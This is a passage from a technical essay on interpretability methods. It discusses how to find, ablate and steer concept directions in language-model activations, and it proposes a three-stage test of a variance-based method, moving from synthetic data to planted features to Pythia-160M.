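Other directions may be useful to the model but hard to name. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights of two Gemma models to find SAE features tied to a coherent group of output words, such as "trust" and "distrust". Only about a quarter of the features qualified. They point out that a feature can have a precise role in directing attention to other tokens without matching any recognisable word.

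Conversely, a concept with a clear name may have no single direction. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the character count lies on a curve in a six-dimensional space. At best, the variance method would return several directions that together span that space. None would represent the character count by itself, so researchers would have to test the whole space at once.

### What interventions can show

Economists can't set a structural shock to zero and run the economy again, but researchers can do this with a network. To ablate feature j, they remove its contribution from the activation and let the later layers continue:

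new x = x − (a_j'x) b_j

where x is measured from its average, a_j is the reading direction and b_j the writing direction. If the output changes, the later layers depend on what was removed. Adding a multiple of b_j instead tests whether raising the coefficient is enough to produce an effect.

Ablating a concept requires both its reading direction and its writing direction. With the directions used earlier, a happy text with no cat in it has activation (0.6, 0.8). Its cat coefficient is zero, so the formula correctly leaves the activation unchanged. A common shortcut instead removes everything along the cat writing direction (1, 0), which gives (0, 0.8). The happy coefficient is still 1, but the shortcut has changed the cat coefficient from 0 to −0.6.

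Removing any vector of the same length may change the output, so an ablation experiment needs a control. Liu and Deng ablated 100 features tied to output words in each of several layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each with a control feature of matched length from the same layer, which was active on the same token but not tied to particular words. The feature tied to output words changed the predicted word's score more than its control did in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. This strongly confirms that the weights predict the effect, but it is less informative about features in general, because Liu and Deng selected features whose writing directions point towards those words.

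Shafran and Geva explain why the same direction can have a large effect in one text and almost none in another. For a small step along a direction, the change in the probability of a concept's words is approximately the product of three numbers:

- Capacity measures how much the step changes the scores of possible next tokens.
- Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the probability that the model already gives to the concept's words.
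- Alignment is the correlation between the score changes and membership of the concept's word list.

Responsiveness is 0.01 when P is 0.01 per cent and 0.1 when P is 1 per cent. If capacity and alignment are the same in two such texts, the same step therefore has ten times the effect in the text with the higher P. In their experiments, low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent, while low alignment could reverse it.

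Capacity was concentrated in about 23 to 47 dimensions, roughly 1 per cent of the residual stream, and these dimensions varied with the text. Directions from differences of means had 90 per cent more capacity than random directions, and linear probes had 38 per cent more. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the high-capacity dimensions, median steering performance rose by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3 per cent. How well a direction detects a concept is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that direction.

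A direction's effect can vary between texts, so an average over many texts is more informative than a single trial. Similarly, the effect of an economic shock can depend on the state of the economy. *A fully nonlinear structural vector autoregressive model identified via independent innovation analysis* (2026) calculates responses from many points in the observed history, divides each by the size of the shock, and names the shocks from the median responses. Researchers could measure a direction's effect across many texts in the same way, and also report how often the effect changes sign.

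### What interventions cannot show

A successful intervention doesn't show that the direction is unique. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, trained steering vectors for 36 kinds of behaviour in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This may be because, under x = Bs, adding any vector v with a_j'v = 1 raises feature j by one. These vectors differ only in their effects on other features, so a test that measures only the intended behaviour can't distinguish them.

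For the same reason, intervening on a direction may not reveal that it reflects the text collection. Adding b₁ + 0.5b₂ would make the output read more like legal text, as expected from the label, and researchers would notice the mistake only if they also measured formality.

An intervention can also fail even when the direction is meaningful. If a later layer responds when either of two features is present, removing one while the other remains changes nothing. Or the concept's words may be so unlikely in the context that a small step along the direction has no noticeable effect. Shafran and Geva found that interventions that kept the text fluent mostly raised the probability of words that were already likely. Only stronger interventions substantially raised the probability of other words, and these made the text less fluent.

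Braun's results suggest a way to check whether a concept needs more than one direction. Steering was more reliable when the difference between paired activations with and without the behaviour pointed in a similar direction from pair to pair. If these differences vary widely in direction for a concept, a single direction probably describes it poorly.

### Scoring directions on new contexts

The test proposed here has three stages, moving from data in which every direction is known to a language model in which none is. All three use contexts held out from fitting. If the estimated directions are right, their coefficients should be uncorrelated in a new context too. The score takes four steps:

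1. Fix the directions using the fitting contexts only.
2. Split the documents of the held-out context into two halves, and calculate the correlation between every pair of coefficients in each half.
3. For each pair, multiply the correlation from one half by the correlation from the other, then average over all pairs. Sampling errors in the two halves are independent, so they largely cancel, leaving roughly the average squared correlation.
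4. Divide by the same average for a random rotation of the whitened axes.

A score near 0 means that the coefficients are uncorrelated in the new context, and a score near 1 means that the method did no better than a random rotation. Dividing by the random-rotation result is essential in high dimensions because even a random rotation leaves tiny correlations, which could otherwise be mistaken for evidence for the directions. For example, if 4,096 features have variances spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 in the held-out context, a random rotation leaves typical correlations of only 0.0045. The held-out context must also differ clearly from the average of the fitting contexts, or every rotation will do well.

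ICA can be scored the same way. SAEs have more coefficients than dimensions and compute them nonlinearly, so their correlations are not comparable. The difference of means gives only one direction for each pair of contexts or labelled classes. SAEs and the difference of means can still serve as baselines for angles and interventions.

### Stage one: known directions

A synthetic test could generate 256-dimensional activations from 256 features, using a random invertible matrix B. It would use ten contexts, with different averages in each and variances drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.5. The fit would use eight contexts, with 102,400 tokens in total, and hold out the other two. One version of the test would have Gaussian coefficients and another would have sparse coefficients.

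The main measure is the angle error, which is the angle after whitening between each estimated direction and the true direction paired with it. Each estimate is paired with a different true direction so that the total angle is as small as possible. Simulations by Bi and colleagues suggest errors of about 8 degrees for joint diagonalisation and about 80 for a random rotation. ICA should do no better than the random rotation on the Gaussian version but well on the sparse one, where an SAE is also a fair comparison. The difference of means should return a mixture of all the features whose averages changed.

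A median error above about 15 degrees would count against the method, and so would an error that doesn't roughly halve when the number of tokens quadruples. All the assumptions hold here, so either result would point to a bug in the program or a method that needs more data than the theory suggests.

The next step is to break the assumptions one at a time, by letting the writing directions move between contexts, letting some features drive others, and using more features than dimensions. If the angle error becomes large while the held-out score stays near 0, the score can't detect that fault, and a good score on a language model wouldn't rule it out. This will happen when the links between features are the same in every context.

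### Stage two: planted features

The second stage tests whether interventions reveal which features a network uses. It uses 80 sparse features whose firing rates vary across ten contexts. These features pass through a fixed random layer with 80 outputs, so the writing directions are known. A small nonlinear network is then trained on those outputs, with a task that depends on 60 of the features and not on the other 20.

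The variance method should find all 80 features, because the unused features also vary. One can then ablate each estimated direction, record how much the network's error rises, and do the same with the true directions. The increases in error for the estimated and true directions should be strongly correlated across features, and ablating the 20 unused features should have almost no effect. Directions from a random rotation each contain a little of every feature, so ablating them should not separate the used features from the unused ones. ICA, an SAE and differences of means should go through the same test.

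If the angle errors were small but the ablation effects didn't match the true ones, that would count against using the method to study what a network does. If ICA matched the true effects equally well throughout, using the changes in variance would have added nothing. A harder version of the test also trains the first layer and represents 120 features in 80 dimensions. The true writing directions are then the columns of that layer's weight matrix.

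### Stage three: a language model

Pythia-160M is a convenient first model because its activations have only 768 dimensions. The test could use activations from a middle layer of the residual stream and text from twelve sources, such as contracts, recipes, novels, code and French news. Five sources would go in set A and five in set B, with two held out. Four hundred tokens per dimension in each set would require about 61,000 tokens from each source. Real features are rarer and less regular than simulated ones, so ten times as many tokens, spaced widely across documents, would be safer.

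One test is to fit two sets of contexts, A and B, separately and match their directions after whitening both sets with one common matrix. With 768 directions, the best matches would have a cosine of about 0.12 by chance alone. Fitting two halves of A's documents separately shows how much agreement to expect when the contexts are the same. The comparison should include only directions whose variance paths are distinct in both sets, since a feature may vary in one set and stay constant in the other.

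*Identification by non-Gaussianity in structural threshold and smooth transition vector autoregressive models* (2024) also requires an economist to attach each name to the matching column in every regime when the matrix B differs between regimes. Similarly, anyone who names a direction using set A should check that the name also fits the matching direction in set B.

Finally, one can ablate the matched directions on the held-out sources and measure the change in the model's next-token probabilities. One can then compare this change with the effect of ablating ICA components, SAE features, differences of means and randomly rotated directions, scaling every removed vector to the same length. For a named direction, one should write down beforehand which words should become less likely and in which texts.

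The researchers should set the thresholds before fitting, using the first two stages as a guide. A held-out score below 0.5 is a reasonable minimum, since the method would then have removed at least half of the average squared correlation that a random rotation leaves. The pattern of failures would help to locate the problem:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The two halves of set A disagree | Too few tokens, or variance paths that are too similar |
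| The halves agree, but sets A and B disagree | Directions or links between features differ between the sets |
| A and B agree, but the held-out score is near 1 | The held-out sources have correlations that the others lack |
| The score is good, but ablation does no more than the random control | The directions describe the text but have little effect on the output |
| ICA or SAEs do as well on every shared measure | Changes in variance add nothing to existing tools |

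The second and third results would be the strongest evidence against the method, because they would mean that its central assumptions fail on ordinary text. The fourth would limit its use for steering but not for describing activations. A direction that passes every test but fits no known concept would still be worth reporting, identified by number rather than by name, along with its variance path and measured effects.
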